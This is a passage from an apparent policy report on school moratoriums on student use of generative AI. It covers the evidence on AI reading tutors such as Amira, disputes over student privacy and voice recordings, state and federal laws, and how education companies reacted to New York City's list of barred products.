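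The largest evaluation compared 39,542 Louisiana students who used Amira in 2023-24 with the same number of similar students who didn't. What Works Clearinghouse, the federal government's research-rating service, reviewed the study in *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026) and accepted it with reservations because students were matched rather than randomly assigned. Amira users scored slightly higher in grades 1 to 3 and slightly lower in kindergarten and grades 4 and 5. First graders who used it averaged 457.9 on a reading test, against 455.1 for those who didn't. Fourth graders who used it averaged 1.7 points lower on the state exam than those who didn't. Every difference was statistically significant, but even tiny differences can be significant in a sample of about 79,000 students.

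Amira Learning describes the effects in Louisiana as modest and "consistently positive", but the clearinghouse's figures for three of the six grades don't fit that description. The company also says Louisiana's education department commissioned the study, whereas Jacobson (2026), in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, reports that Amira did.

As with Khanmigo, few students used Amira as intended. Depending on the grade, only 5% to 19% reached the recommended 20 minutes a week. Students who used it more did better, but Susanna Loeb, who directs Stanford's tutoring research center, told Jacobson that this doesn't prove Amira caused the improvement. Children who stick with a reading program might have improved anyway.

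Supporters also cite results from Utah. *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of the Early Interactive Reading Software Program (EISP)* (Altermatt, Gallyer and colleagues, 2025) found that reading software produced gains of 0.26 standard deviations among kindergartners who used it as much as recommended. The gains were much smaller in 1st and 3rd grade, and there was no clear gain in 2nd. But the evaluation pooled 11 products, and two of them had 83% of the users. Amira had about 6%, and only 23% of its users used it as much as recommended. Jacobson cites a separate Utah result for Amira alone, in which struggling readers who used it did better than similar children who didn't, but only 249 of the 8,036 at-risk children had used it for the recommended time.

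Amira has a "moderate" rating on Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programs, based on two other studies. In one, a randomized trial of 178 struggling readers, students assigned to Amira scored well above those assigned to read silently. In the other, which compared matched students in Texas, Amira users gained 0.26 standard deviations in kindergarten and 0.06 in 1st grade. The kindergarten result conflicts with Louisiana's.

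Baltimore County's own case for Amira was weaker than any of these. The Baltimore Banner reported in 2024 that the share of students reading proficiently at Westowne Elementary rose 12 percentage points in a year, to about 65%, and that multilingual learners gained almost 20 points. The school had no comparison group, so other teaching could explain the gains.

Boston University (2026) announced in March that it would run a randomized trial of Amira, an AI reading tutor. The trial will compare Amira with one-on-one human tutoring and with ordinary classroom teaching. It may give school boards better evidence, but even a clear result would apply mainly to a program that listens to children read aloud, and would be of little help to a board deciding whether to allow ChatGPT.

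### Privacy and safety

Amira records children's lessons so that teachers can listen for mistakes. Parents in New Mexico asked how long the company kept the recordings and what it did with them. In August, the Las Cruces district told families that it had disabled recording, would stop using Amira's tutoring program and would offer a paper test on request, Jacobson reports. The company says it doesn't use the recordings for commercial purposes.

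That assurance leaves open whether training AI on students' voices counts as a commercial purpose. Evidence for ESSA describes Amira's AI as having learned from "millions of student voice samples" but doesn't specify where the samples came from, or whether they include recordings from schools that are now customers. Many parents would call it commercial if a company used children's voices to improve a product it sells. School boards could settle the matter by defining "commercial purpose" in the contract.

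Mayor Mamdani defended New York's policy partly on privacy grounds, saying families deserved to know that "their children's data won't be mined by big tech", according to Klein. The main objection is that a ban on generative AI protects privacy poorly. A math program with no chatbot can also collect and keep data about a child, and a moratorium doesn't delete what a company already has. Privacy agreements address the problem more directly if districts sign them, but campaigners in Chicago say their district often hasn't.

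There is less research on companion chatbots, which New York bans in every grade. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Loeb's center, warns that young people increasingly use AI to form emotional bonds and that the effects on their development are unknown. The two trials in Walker and colleagues' review both involved university students. In one, two weeks with an AI companion increased students' confidence in social situations. In the other, a well-being app increased resilience and reduced loneliness over six weeks but had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. School boards cannot infer from either trial how such a product would affect a lonely 11-year-old. Schools also lose little academically by banning companions, because none of the learning gains in the table came from one.

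AI-made images of classmates can harm students who have never used AI. A Frederick County board member cited such images as one reason for concern about the technology. Blocking image generators on school laptops removes one way to make them, but students can still use their phones. Palm Beach County's policy prohibits malicious deepfakes themselves, so it can cover a student who made one without a school device. A district that bans AI tools would still need a similar rule.

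### Would a ban widen the gap between rich and poor?

Jean-Claude Brizard warned that poor children would fall behind in skill with AI, so a trial in which AI does little for math scores doesn't refute him. One study in the Stanford review offers him some support. Among 179 American undergraduates, those better at prompting a chatbot and checking its output learned more from it. If children pick up those skills mainly at home, poor children could fall further behind.

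But even when every child has access at school, some benefit less than others. Robinson and colleagues found that the children who used the AI reading tutor in the elementary school trials tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. In Utah, poorer students and multilingual learners used reading software less than their classmates did.

Which students gain most also depends on the program. In Sierra Leone, students who were already stronger at math gained more. In Taiwan, 770 high school students took a five-month Python course with an AI tutor. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher when software chose the order of practice problems to suit each of them. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools benefited most. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the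 trial is evidence for better ordering of problems but doesn't show whether students learn more with AI than without it.

Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers still don't know whether AI narrows or widens educational inequality. Brizard's argument is therefore a stronger case for teaching all children how AI works than for putting a chatbot on every laptop. New York requires such lessons only in high school. It could respond to his argument by offering them earlier, without student accounts.

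### Why disabled students and English learners get exceptions

The exceptions for disabled students exist because federal law requires districts to provide the assistive technology in a student's IEP or 504 plan. Civil-rights law also requires districts to help English learners take part in lessons, but it doesn't require them to use AI.

A further, practical argument for allowing AI is that a student who can't yet read English may need a translation before starting the harder thinking in a lesson, even if the same tool would let another student avoid that work.

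Research offers limited support for that argument. Altermatt and colleagues found that reading software in Utah helped students in special education more than their classmates in kindergarten and in grades 2 and 3. It also helped multilingual learners more than their classmates in kindergarten. But the study covered reading software in general, much of which may not use generative AI, so the results don't justify an exception for every chatbot.

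The exceptions also leave out some children who need them. A student with undiagnosed dyslexia has no IEP, and evaluations take time, so a ban that exempts only students with documented needs would deny that student a tool that a diagnosed classmate could keep. For English learners, it is hard to decide what counts as support. Translating the instructions for an essay clearly does, but translating the finished essay may defeat the purpose of an English class.

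### Preparing for work, and AI at home

In Frederick County, Rae Gallagher voted against the ban partly because it might leave students less prepared for college. New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, made a similar argument for allowing some AI in high school, saying the city had to prepare older students for a world where AI is already part of daily life.

No trial has followed children long enough to test this. Studies of working adults, summarized by Contractor and Reyes, suggest that people may need to know a subject before AI can help them get better at it. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. This evidence is consistent with New York's plan to keep AI from students until high school, although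 15-year-olds are still beginners in most subjects.

Delay may also do little harm to younger students, because today's 8th graders will finish high school in 2031 and the chatbots they use at work will probably be very different from those of 2026. The argument for preparation is stronger for 12th graders, who may start college next fall and have to decide for themselves when to use AI.

The most common practical objection is that students will use AI at home anyway. Researchers have found signs of this in 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a math program used from 5th grade to college. They compared text problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The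 researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another reason for that pattern. One of them, Rismanchian, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

This evidence helps both sides because it strengthens the case that AI can damage learning, but also suggests that much of the damage happens where a school's web filter has no effect. Teachers can respond by having students write and solve problems in class, on paper if necessary, as some in Frederick and Baltimore already do. A ban makes this easier to enforce during lessons, but teachers can do it without one. If they don't move this work into class, students could still use AI on homework as easily as before, even with a ban.

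### What a one-year suspension can show

Nobody has run a trial comparing schools that suspended AI with schools that kept it. The best estimate of what a middle school would lose by suspending AI comes from Tennessee, and it is close to zero if the school keeps its ordinary practice software. A district could lose more if its teachers had built AI into their lessons as carefully as teachers in Sierra Leone did.

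The possible benefit is harder to estimate because districts rarely know how much students were using AI at school to avoid work. A suspension can protect learning only to the extent that students were doing this and don't do the same at home. To find out how common it was, New York and Los Angeles would need usage records from before September and samples of students' unaided work.

Test scores for 2026-27 won't settle whether restricting AI helps students learn. Both cities restricted AI and screen time in the same year, across all their schools, so if reading scores rise in Los Angeles, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of blocking chatbots from the effect of reducing screen time. New York could learn more from its high school pilots, which are limited to 50,000 students and leave many similar classes for comparison. If the city chose the pilot classes by lottery and gave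 students in both groups the same test without AI, it could learn whether the five AI products in the pilots work. It has not announced a plan to do this.

One year is also a short time in which to measure effects on learning. Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on whether gains from AI last, and most of the experiments ended within days or months. New York's coalition has to make its recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. By then the city should know whether teachers could manage without the tools and which students needed exceptions, but it will probably have to decide whether to extend the moratorium without knowing how it affected learning.

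## What have state and federal officials done?

State legislatures have restricted cellphones in schools across most of the country, and many have also passed measures on AI. In *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for New Mexico lawmakers, Ortiz (2026) counts 24 states that have enacted laws or resolutions on AI in education since 2025. Legislators in 31 states introduced 134 such bills in 2026 by late May. But few of the measures in the brief affect whether students can use chatbots at school. Maine ordered a study, Michigan funded a research hub, and Alabama created a council whose duties include AI careers.

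States that want to shape student use can issue guidance, require every district to adopt a policy, limit particular uses by law, or order schools to use a particular product. None of the enacted laws Ortiz describes requires districts to take generative AI away from students the way New York City and Los Angeles did.

### Guidance

New Mexico's Public Education Department published AI guidance in May 2025. To develop it, the department worked with two universities in the state and a research institute in North Carolina, hosted a two-day summit, and held three public sessions. The guidance sets out what students should understand about AI at different grade levels and covers teaching methods, academic integrity and local rules.

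No school has to follow it. Ortiz, an analyst for the legislature's education committee, writes that it is unclear whether schools use it. A New Mexico district could have copied New York's moratorium or bought every student a chatbot subscription without breaking any state law specific to AI.

Guidance can still help a small district that has nobody to write a policy, but it often doesn't help with the hardest work. Education Week (2026) reported in January that members of SETDA, an association of state education-technology officials, were still asking how to vet AI tools and the companies that sell them. The article also raised the complaint that legislators had paid too little attention to vendor transparency, so each district had to ask vendors for information itself.

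### Requiring districts to have a policy

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, signed the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act in May 2026. The act required the state education department to issue recommendations and gave districts 120 days after that to adopt their own policies. The department had presented guidelines to the State Board of Education in February, but it held them back to make sure they complied with the new law, the news site Maryland Matters reported.

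The districts' deadline was 22 October, so the department must have issued the guidance around 24 June.

The guidance has eight elements, including data privacy, bias and keeping instruction "human-centered." Districts should clearly define appropriate AI use. They must apply the department's criteria before approving a tool and keep reviewing it for safety and effectiveness. Jing Liu, an education-policy professor at the University of Maryland, called the guidelines a good start but said they would have to keep changing because AI's capabilities change from month to month.

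The law leaves the main decision to districts. Frederick County banned student use in every grade, Wicomico drafted a policy that allowed it, and Anne Arundel was still debating restrictions in November. A full ban partly conflicts with one of the law's original aims, preparing students for work. State Senator Katie Fry Hester sponsored a version that focused on that aim, along with guardrails and teacher training, according to Maryland Matters. But Frederick makes exceptions for AI literacy lessons and for courses that require AI, so its students can still get some of that preparation.

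The duty to vet tools may make restriction more likely in some places. Frederick's staff had vetted only Gemini, so when the board turned against it, the district had no vetted alternative to offer students.

Ohio set an earlier deadline. Its 2025 budget law required the education department to write a model AI policy by the end of that year. Every school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and STEM school had to adopt the model or write its own policy by 1 July 2026. The law, quoted in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, requires local schools to have "a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" but doesn't specify what the policy must contain.

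A coalition of Ohio educators, businesses, nonprofits and officials had recommended more detailed policies that define how students and staff may use AI, protect personal information, and explain how the district evaluates vendors' products. But these were only recommendations, and a district that simply banned student AI use would apparently comply with the law.

Schools can have an AI policy and still not know which tools their students can access. Every Ohio district should have had a policy by the start of this school year, but Google's decision to open Gemini to all K-12 students surprised the principal in Plymouth.

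Tennessee and Arkansas also require local AI policies. Idaho passed what Ortiz considers the most comprehensive law in the country. It requires local policies, AI literacy standards and rules for buying AI products, and it bars schools from replacing teachers with AI.

Virginia's 2026 law could affect bans more because it requires school boards' AI policies to be consistent with the state's guidance on "equitable use." Fairfax County's ban in elementary schools lasts until its board adopts a formal policy. If the state's guidance is based on the assumption that young children will use AI in class, the county may struggle to make the ban permanent.

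### Limits on AI and screens

A law Utah passed in 2026 mainly restricts how schools use AI. Klein reports that schools may not use it to grade student work or make high-stakes decisions about students' learning. Roche (2026) describes a narrower rule in *Burbio School Tracker 6/23*, a newsletter from a company that sells data on school districts. Under that rule, AI may not grade work "independently." If Roche's wording is accurate, a teacher could presumably let AI suggest a grade and then approve it.

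Utah's law affects students more through its limits on devices. School boards must adopt policies that prohibit digital devices from kindergarten through 3rd grade, with a few exceptions, Education Week reported. They must also end programs that give each student in grades 4 to 6 a device to take home. Students can't use chatbots without a device, so in the youngest grades the law has nearly the same effect as New York's moratorium, although it doesn't ban student AI. It restricts 7th graders much less, while New York's moratorium still applies to them in full.

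Utah's HB 273 and Alabama's HB 78 were the first laws to restrict classroom screen time in the early elementary years, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. State debates about student technology had often centered on distractions and personal devices, but by June 2026 they also covered instructional screen time, social media and online safety, according to *How States Are Rethinking and Redefining Student Technology Use in Schools* (Nicholson and Bloomquist, 2026).

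Counts of states with new laws vary, probably because they include different laws. Stateline's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026) counts four states that passed laws on screen time for children from childcare through 5th grade. Klein, citing Education Week's Market Brief, reports seven states with laws on school-issued devices and digital tools but does not name them. Roche counts eleven states with laws restricting classroom technology and screen time.

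Roche describes the laws of seven states, though these may not be the same seven that Market Brief counted. The table adds details from Stateline, Ortiz and Whiteboard Advisors' *Screen time legislation is moving fast*.

| State | Main rules on classroom technology | Reported rules on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | No devices in K-3, with a few exceptions; limits in later grades; limits on behavioral tracking | No independent grading or high-stakes decisions by AI |
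| Iowa | At most 60 minutes of digital instruction a day in K-5, except for special education, assessments and computer science | None |
| Alabama | Screen-time standards for preschool, licensed childcare and kindergarten from January 2027 | None in this law |
| Tennessee | Priority for teacher-led instruction; limits on non-educational device use | None in this law; a 2024 law requires local AI policies |
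| Indiana | Similar to Tennessee; parents can add filters and limits to devices used at home | None |
| Virginia | Lessons on the addictive potential of electronic devices | None in this law; another 2026 law covers local AI policies |
| Vermont | Accountability rules for vendors, reviews of effectiveness and a technology registry | None specific to AI |

Utah's classroom-technology law is the only one in these accounts with a specific rule for AI, and that rule covers what schools may do with it. An Iowa 4th grader could apparently use a chatbot for part of the daily hour if the district allowed it.

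Nevada passed a more targeted restriction in 2025, which, according to Ortiz, prohibits public schools from using AI to do the work of counselors, psychologists or social workers. New York City's ban on companion chatbots addresses a similar worry but goes further, because students can't use one at school even if it isn't meant to replace a counselor.

Bills that failed in Illinois and North Carolina in 2026 would have let parents opt their children out of digital devices and online assignments altogether, Roche reports. The Illinois bill would also have prohibited vendors from using student data to train AI. North Carolina legislators considered a separate bill to require lessons in AI literacy.

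### New Mexico's required reading test

New Mexico required its youngest students to use Amira, an AI product that some districts later rejected. In an April 2025 memo, the state's education secretary, Mariana Padilla, told superintendents that every child in kindergarten through 2nd grade would have to take a reading test on Amira at the beginning, middle and end of the year, starting in 2025–2026 (Padilla (2025), in *School Year 2025–2026 Assessment & Accountability Program Requirements*). Children who were not yet proficient would also have to take a test every month.

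The state had previously tested reading with software from Istation, which merged with Amira Learning in 2024. Ortiz found it unclear how the department had vetted Amira, which every kindergartner had to use, or whom it had consulted, although the department had held a summit on optional guidance for schools. The state also had no privacy standards specific to AI and no formal process for evaluating AI products.

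There were practical reasons to use Amira. It screens for dyslexia in English and Spanish, and Ortiz lists a 96% rate of agreement with human raters. Robbins reported that, according to Albuquerque officials, the district's 1st and 2nd graders earned their highest reading scores since at least 2021 while using it. But only 34% of 1st and 39% of 2nd graders were proficient, and the increase doesn't show how much Amira contributed.

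The dispute was mostly about voice recordings. Santa Fe paused Amira on 30 July and gave the state until 14 August to provide direction on privacy. If none came, the district planned to use i-Ready, which doesn't record students' voices. Los Alamos chose DIBELS, a reading test given by a teacher. Its superintendent, Jennifer Guy, wrote to Padilla that families wanted to know where Amira stored the recordings, how long it kept them and who could hear them.

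Ortiz had partly answered the second question in May, saying that the recordings were kept "in de-identified format" for as long as the state's contract lasted, though districts could request deletion. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, notes that Amira's privacy policy lets districts decide how long the company keeps recordings. The policy also lets the company use information from students to improve its services. Removing a child's name from a recording may not satisfy a parent who objects to the company having the child's voice.

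Albuquerque, the state's largest district, first said it would simply follow the state's requirements. On 26 August, after parents pressed it to drop Amira, it said it would keep the program but record less and delete more data, according to KUNM's *THURS* (2026). *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reported on 1 September that Las Cruces had gone further and deleted recordings.

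By then, 18 districts and charter schools had chosen other tests. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) lists Santa Fe, Farmington and Roswell among them. New Mexico has 89 districts and 100 charter schools, so fewer than one in ten had opted out. The department still required Amira but let districts use an alternative, so in practice Amira was the default rather than mandatory.

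In late August, a bipartisan group of 35 lawmakers asked the department to tell parents more about Amira and, in future, to require their consent before collecting children's data. They also worried that training on children's recordings could change how the software performed, which they called "model drift." Amira disputed the concerns about drift and student data.

The department offered to meet the lawmakers and gave districts more control over recordings, which districts could delete daily, weekly or at the end of the school year, or not save at all. The department also noted that the test has a paper version.

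Its spokesperson, Janelle Taylor García, objected to treating Amira like a chatbot, telling Romero that the test was "not an open or generative AI system, chatbot, or large language model." Her statement appears to conflict with New York officials' list of products that their moratorium on generative AI would affect, which included Amira. Both could be right, because García was describing the reading assessment and Amira also sells a tutor. A district that copied New York's rule might have to switch off the tutor but be able to keep the test.

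The New Mexico refusals don't count as following New York or Los Angeles, because the first came before September and they concerned the privacy of one product. But the dispute shows how a state mandate could make it harder for a district to restrict student AI use. Idaho also requires Amira for early literacy testing, so a district there might need the state's permission to use another test if it wanted to remove all student-facing AI.

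In November, the New Mexico department proposed a wider rule on student data. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reports that the rule would allow some AI training on student data and would not apply retroactively to existing vendor contracts. If it passes in that form, it won't cover the contract that started the dispute, but it could cover a replacement, since the department was already accepting proposals for future reading and math tests. The department also maintained that Amira's recordings were not biometric voiceprints.

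### State officials after 2 September

A general news search found no response from any state education chief to the restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles. The search did not cover each state's announcements or board meetings, so the chiefs in New York, California, Illinois, Texas, Florida and Massachusetts may have responded without making national news. The closest thing to an official response is a defense of student AI use by a spokesperson for the Arizona education department.

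Earlier actions in those six states give some idea of where officials were starting from:

- **New York:** A bill called the FOCUS Act would ban devices for young students, restrict how older students use them, and require a parent's signature before a child uses a school device. It was in committee in both houses around August, according to Linewize's *K-12 Leader's Guide to State Screen Time Legislation*, from a company that sells web filters to schools.
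- **Massachusetts:** Negotiators from the two chambers were working on a bill that would require published screen-time limits.
- **California:** The legislature told the state superintendent to convene a working group on AI. A bill would let districts offer kindergartners take-home devices but not require them to take one.
- **Illinois:** A 2025 law directed the state to produce AI guidance for districts.
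- **Florida:** Since 2024, a state grant program has helped districts pay for subscriptions to an AI platform and for teacher training.
- **Texas:** The state has authorized Amira for use in its schools.

New York State's bill is the closest to New York City's package, but it would extend the screen-time rules rather than the AI moratorium. Florida's grants, by contrast, make it cheaper for a district to keep using AI.

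The search also did not cover bills filed for 2027, but work in some states is unfinished. Missouri's House voted 143-10 for a bill requiring school boards to write their own screen-time rules. The Senate had its own version ready, but the session ended before it could pass. Whiteboard Advisors expects the issue to return in 2027. Maine's study, which includes a survey of educators on AI restrictions, is meant for the legislature that convened on 2 December.

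New Mexico's legislators will also have more time in 2027, when their session lasts 60 days. An AI working group had advised them to save major proposals for that session because the 2026 session lasted only 30 days. Ortiz suggests they consider requiring districts to adopt AI policies, making vendors certify that they comply with privacy rules, keeping a state list of vetted tools, and prohibiting AI from doing the work of counselors. Ortiz's list does not include a moratorium on student use.

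### Mixed signals from Washington

The federal government has mostly encouraged schools to use AI. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to bring AI into K-12 education and train teachers to use it. The order created a White House task force and authorized the education secretary to favor AI projects when awarding discretionary grants. Ortiz reports that the Education Department began doing so on 13 May 2026.

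Trump's officials have also been enthusiastic about technology that does not exist yet. Klein reported that First Lady Melania Trump appeared with a humanoid robot at a White House summit and promoted the idea of an always-available robot teacher called Plato.

But in the same month the grant priority took effect, the Office of the Surgeon General recommended that schools limit students' screen time to improve their concentration, learning and health. Kirsten Baesler, the assistant secretary for elementary and secondary education, instead urged schools to ask whether a product had "educational value" and not just how many minutes students spent on it.

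The advice conflicts less than it appears to. A school can reduce screen time in 2nd grade and still train teachers to use AI, and New York City's policy does both. Baesler's test doesn't settle whether students should use AI, because a board could apply it to reject a chatbot with no evidence that it improves learning. The test is harder to reconcile with a uniform cap on screen time, which treats an hour of video games the same as an hour of reading practice.

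None of these federal statements was a response to the two cities' restrictions, and it is unclear whether federal officials have commented on the restrictions since September. The executive order doesn't require districts to let students use AI.

The grants could still influence some decisions. Federal officials have more choice over discretionary grants than over formula grants, which follow fixed criteria such as enrollment and poverty. A district that suspends student use could apply for money to train teachers, since both New York and Los Angeles allow teachers to use AI. It would have a harder time getting money for a student chatbot that its own rules prohibit.

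## How have education-technology companies responded?

When New York City announced its moratorium on 2 September, Mayor Mamdani said the city would drop or disable the AI in more than 38 programs it had previously allowed. He did not name them. Chalkbeat asked for the list for more than a month and published it on 23 October. The list includes widely used reading and math curriculums, student assessment tools and a chatbot developed by the Education Department (Chalkbeat, *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). Reporters contacted the companies behind all 38 products. A handful had already turned off their AI and had the city's permission to continue operating in schools. Several others said they didn't know why their products were on the list.

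### How products got on the list

The city has not fully explained how it chose the 38 products. In September, officials said the products had citywide contracts, which companies generally need for larger sales, according to Chalkbeat. Principals can buy cheaper software directly, so the list probably misses some AI that individual schools bought.

Every product is also supposed to pass the department's ERMA review. According to New York City Public Schools, the review covers data privacy and security but not bias or whether the product helps children learn. A reading program with a chatbot could therefore have passed ERMA in the spring and broken the new rule in September. Education Week reported in August that the city had begun requiring vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do. Some products may be on the list because of what their makers told the city, though that wouldn't explain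 why it includes products from companies that deny having any prohibited AI.

A company on the list must turn off its student-facing generative AI or lose its place in the schools. Mamdani said the city would work with companies that fell short of its standards, but that "those standards have to be public", Klein reported. The product names stayed private for another seven weeks. BetaNYC says the department had earlier told parents that non-disclosure agreements with vendors prevented it from naming its AI products.

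Experts warned that principals and teachers would struggle to check their software at short notice (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*).

The table shows what had happened to some of the products by late October. Most of the details come from 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese news digest compiled from foreign reports.

| Product | What the company said or did | Result |
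|---|---|---|
| All In Learning, for student assessments | Turned off AI scoring | Approved; used in more than 100 city schools |
| Magma Math | Turned off AI-generated hints | Approved on 5 October |
| Amira, a reading tutor | Asked the city in September what the policy meant for it | Barred |
| Read 180 and Arriba la Lectura, reading programs from HMH | Said they have no student-facing AI | On the list |
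| Wordly, a translation tool | Said it doesn't use generative AI | On the list |
| Teaching Assistant, the city's own chatbot | Built by the Education Department with Microsoft | Turned off |

The department had put Teaching Assistant in six schools the previous year. Its presence on the list is some evidence that the city did not apply the rule only to outside companies.

The moratorium applies less obviously to All In Learning, because software that scores a quiz doesn't necessarily show students anything AI has written. But New York separately prohibits using AI for grading, so the company would have had a problem even if its scoring feature fell outside the moratorium.

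### Which companies say the city got it wrong?

HMH, one of the largest American curriculum publishers, objected on the first day. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, had said that AI would be turned off in the digital version of Into Reading, HMH's elementary reading curriculum. A company spokesperson told Chalkbeat that "there is no student-facing AI in Into Reading". The company later said the same about Read 180 and Arriba la Lectura.

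HMH does sell AI for schools, though. In April, Class Size Matters' *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI* (2026) criticized HMH's writing program, Writable, and its partnership with Amira. The group objected that Writable's privacy agreement let HMH use data for "product improvement", which the group considers a violation of state law. The dispute may have arisen because the city was looking at the products HMH sells alongside its reading programs while the company was describing the programs themselves, but neither the city nor HMH has confirmed this.

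Wordly has two arguments. It says its translation doesn't use generative AI, and New York's policy lets English learners keep the tools they need. The second looks stronger. A translation app produces new text, so the city could reasonably count it as generative AI under a broad definition, but an exception for English learners would probably cover a tool that translates for them.

The department responded to the companies that its restrictions apply to student-facing generative features and not necessarily to whole products. It told Chalkbeat that it was working with companies to find out whether they could disable those features. That is reasonable for a company like Magma Math, which had a feature to turn off, but it doesn't help HMH much if, as the company insists, its reading programs have nothing to disable.

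On 2 September, Brady said Amira would turn off its AI, while the AI Moratorium Coalition welcomed what it took to be the end of Amira in city schools, according to K-12 Dive. The company said 222 schools were using the program. By October, officials had concluded that Amira's main functions could not work without AI and had barred it, 商傳媒 reports.

That reason is incomplete because Amira's speech recognition alone would not obviously break a rule about generative AI. The city may have found generative AI elsewhere in the tutor, but the published accounts don't identify such a feature.

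### AI that isn't generative

Suppose a first grader reading "the cat sat" aloud says "sap" instead of "sat". A speech-recognition program turns the recording into likely sounds or words, compares them with the sentence on the screen, and marks the third word as a mistake. The program uses AI to identify what the child said. It doesn't write new sentences, and a publisher may have written every passage the child sees.

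Adaptive question selection works differently but doesn't need generative AI either. The program keeps an estimate of the student's ability and updates it after each answer. In one simple and widely used model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where *a* is the student's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the student has a 50% chance of getting the question right. On a question two units easier, the chance is about 88%. The program learns most from a question when it can't predict the answer, so it looks for one whose difficulty is close to the student's estimated ability. It picks that question from a bank that people may have written years earlier.

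Now suppose the student gets the question wrong and asks for help. The program still isn't using generative AI if it displays a hint that a teacher wrote in advance. If a language model writes a hint about this student's mistake, the program is using generative AI, even though the two hints could look identical on the screen.

The companies' objections are therefore plausible but hard for an outsider to check. Leonie Haimson, who leads Class Size Matters, warned against taking companies' word about their AI and called for a more transparent, independent review, 商傳媒 reports. The department could settle many disputes by publishing which feature it objects to in each product, along with the company's reply.

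The city would also have to keep checking products after approving them. In *Study*, a 29 September article for the education news site EdSurge, Apfel reports that companies update the AI in their products behind the scenes, which makes it hard for schools to know whether the products still work as promised. A program that had no generative AI when the city approved it could have some by the spring.

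### The industry's complaint about evidence

The day after New York's announcement, the consultancy Whiteboard Advisors complained in its newsletter that policymakers and influencers were treating all school AI as the same. It argued that a program that listens to a first grader and flags a risk of dyslexia has little in common with an unsupervised chatbot for a 14-year-old. But it also blamed vendors for much of the backlash, citing their marketing and commercial incentives.

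It also reported a sharper complaint from an unnamed company founder. The founder argued that education technology has had 30 years to prove that it works and mostly hasn't, yet schools were banning only products that fell into a vague "AI" category, including some with good evidence. Companies that had refused for decades to run randomized trials, the founder said, could keep selling.

The founder is right that a moratorium on generative AI doesn't select for quality, since it rules out a chatbot that did well in a trial but allows a math game with no evidence behind it. But few companies could make this argument for their own products. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined ten providers and found that only one offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning, according to Apfel. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) describes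 the providers' claims about AI as confident and the evidence for them as limited.

New York has also promised a review that would partly address the founder's objection. The city said it would examine all classroom technology, with or without AI, and bar anything that wasn't "mission-critical to learning", K-12 Dive reported. The review is supposed to consider safety, ethics, prior research, teaching results and user feedback. If the city carries it out, it could bar a company's products for lack of evidence even if they don't use generative AI.

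Jaime Casap defended Amira more forcefully in an opinion article for EdSurge on 5 October. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* begins with the year's measles outbreaks and compares families' rejection of vaccines with the backlash against AI reading tests in New Mexico. The comparison gives Amira too much credit, because vaccines have decades of strong evidence behind them and the results for Amira are mixed. Casap's case is stronger for the reading test than for the tutor, since a test only has to identify the children who need help.

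Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, wants students to learn about AI, but its representative Yvette Renteria supported a pause for now in EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026). The organization had spent months testing leading chatbots with simulated teenagers and had not yet found one that was valuable for children and learning. Those tests covered chatbots, so they provide little evidence about Magma Math. Renteria also cited a survey in which more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to using it on a personal device.

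### The companies in New York's pilots

New York City has restricted student AI use but made exceptions for products from Quill, Edia, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel. New York City Public Schools says it looked for tools that had passed its privacy and security review and that help high school students with writing or math while the students do their own thinking. It says it also wanted products that support project-based learning or let teachers build AI tools for their own classes.

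Brisk's chief executive, Arman Jaffer, made a case for AI in teaching in an interview with Whiteboard Advisors, published in the same newsletter as its criticism of the moratorium. He discussed how AI could give students faster feedback, make lessons more coherent and save teachers time. Brisk can sell that kind of help to teachers even where students can't use its product.

Each school can run the pilots in only a few classes, so they are too small to replace normal sales to the city's high schools. They are probably most valuable to the companies as evidence. Erin Mote, who heads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, told K-12 Dive that the pilots could show whether the tools improve results for students. The department says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". A good result in New York would help the companies sell to other districts, but if the evaluation is weak, they could cite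 the city as a prominent customer without having shown that their products work.

Critics of the moratorium's exceptions dispute the city's choices. Haimson (2026) objected to the pilots and other products on 16 October in *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools*, and advised parents on how to push back.

### What the trade groups said

In early September, some of the strongest public warnings came from nonprofits that promote education technology, not companies. They feared that other districts would copy New York, K-12 Dive reported. Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise said that banning AI in school software was "like asking someone to remove added sugar in your food", because it was everywhere. Magma Math, though, removed AI from its software in just under five weeks. Brizard also thought New York's policy was at odds with a recent letter in which the US Education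 Department distinguished classroom technology from recreational screen use. But the department also acknowledged in the letter that states and local officials should make these decisions.

Mote was less alarmed. She opposed strict limits on screen minutes but saw the moratorium as a chance for New York to collect better evidence before buying more AI. Two weeks after the announcements, *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026) still reported fears of "ripple effects" in other districts.

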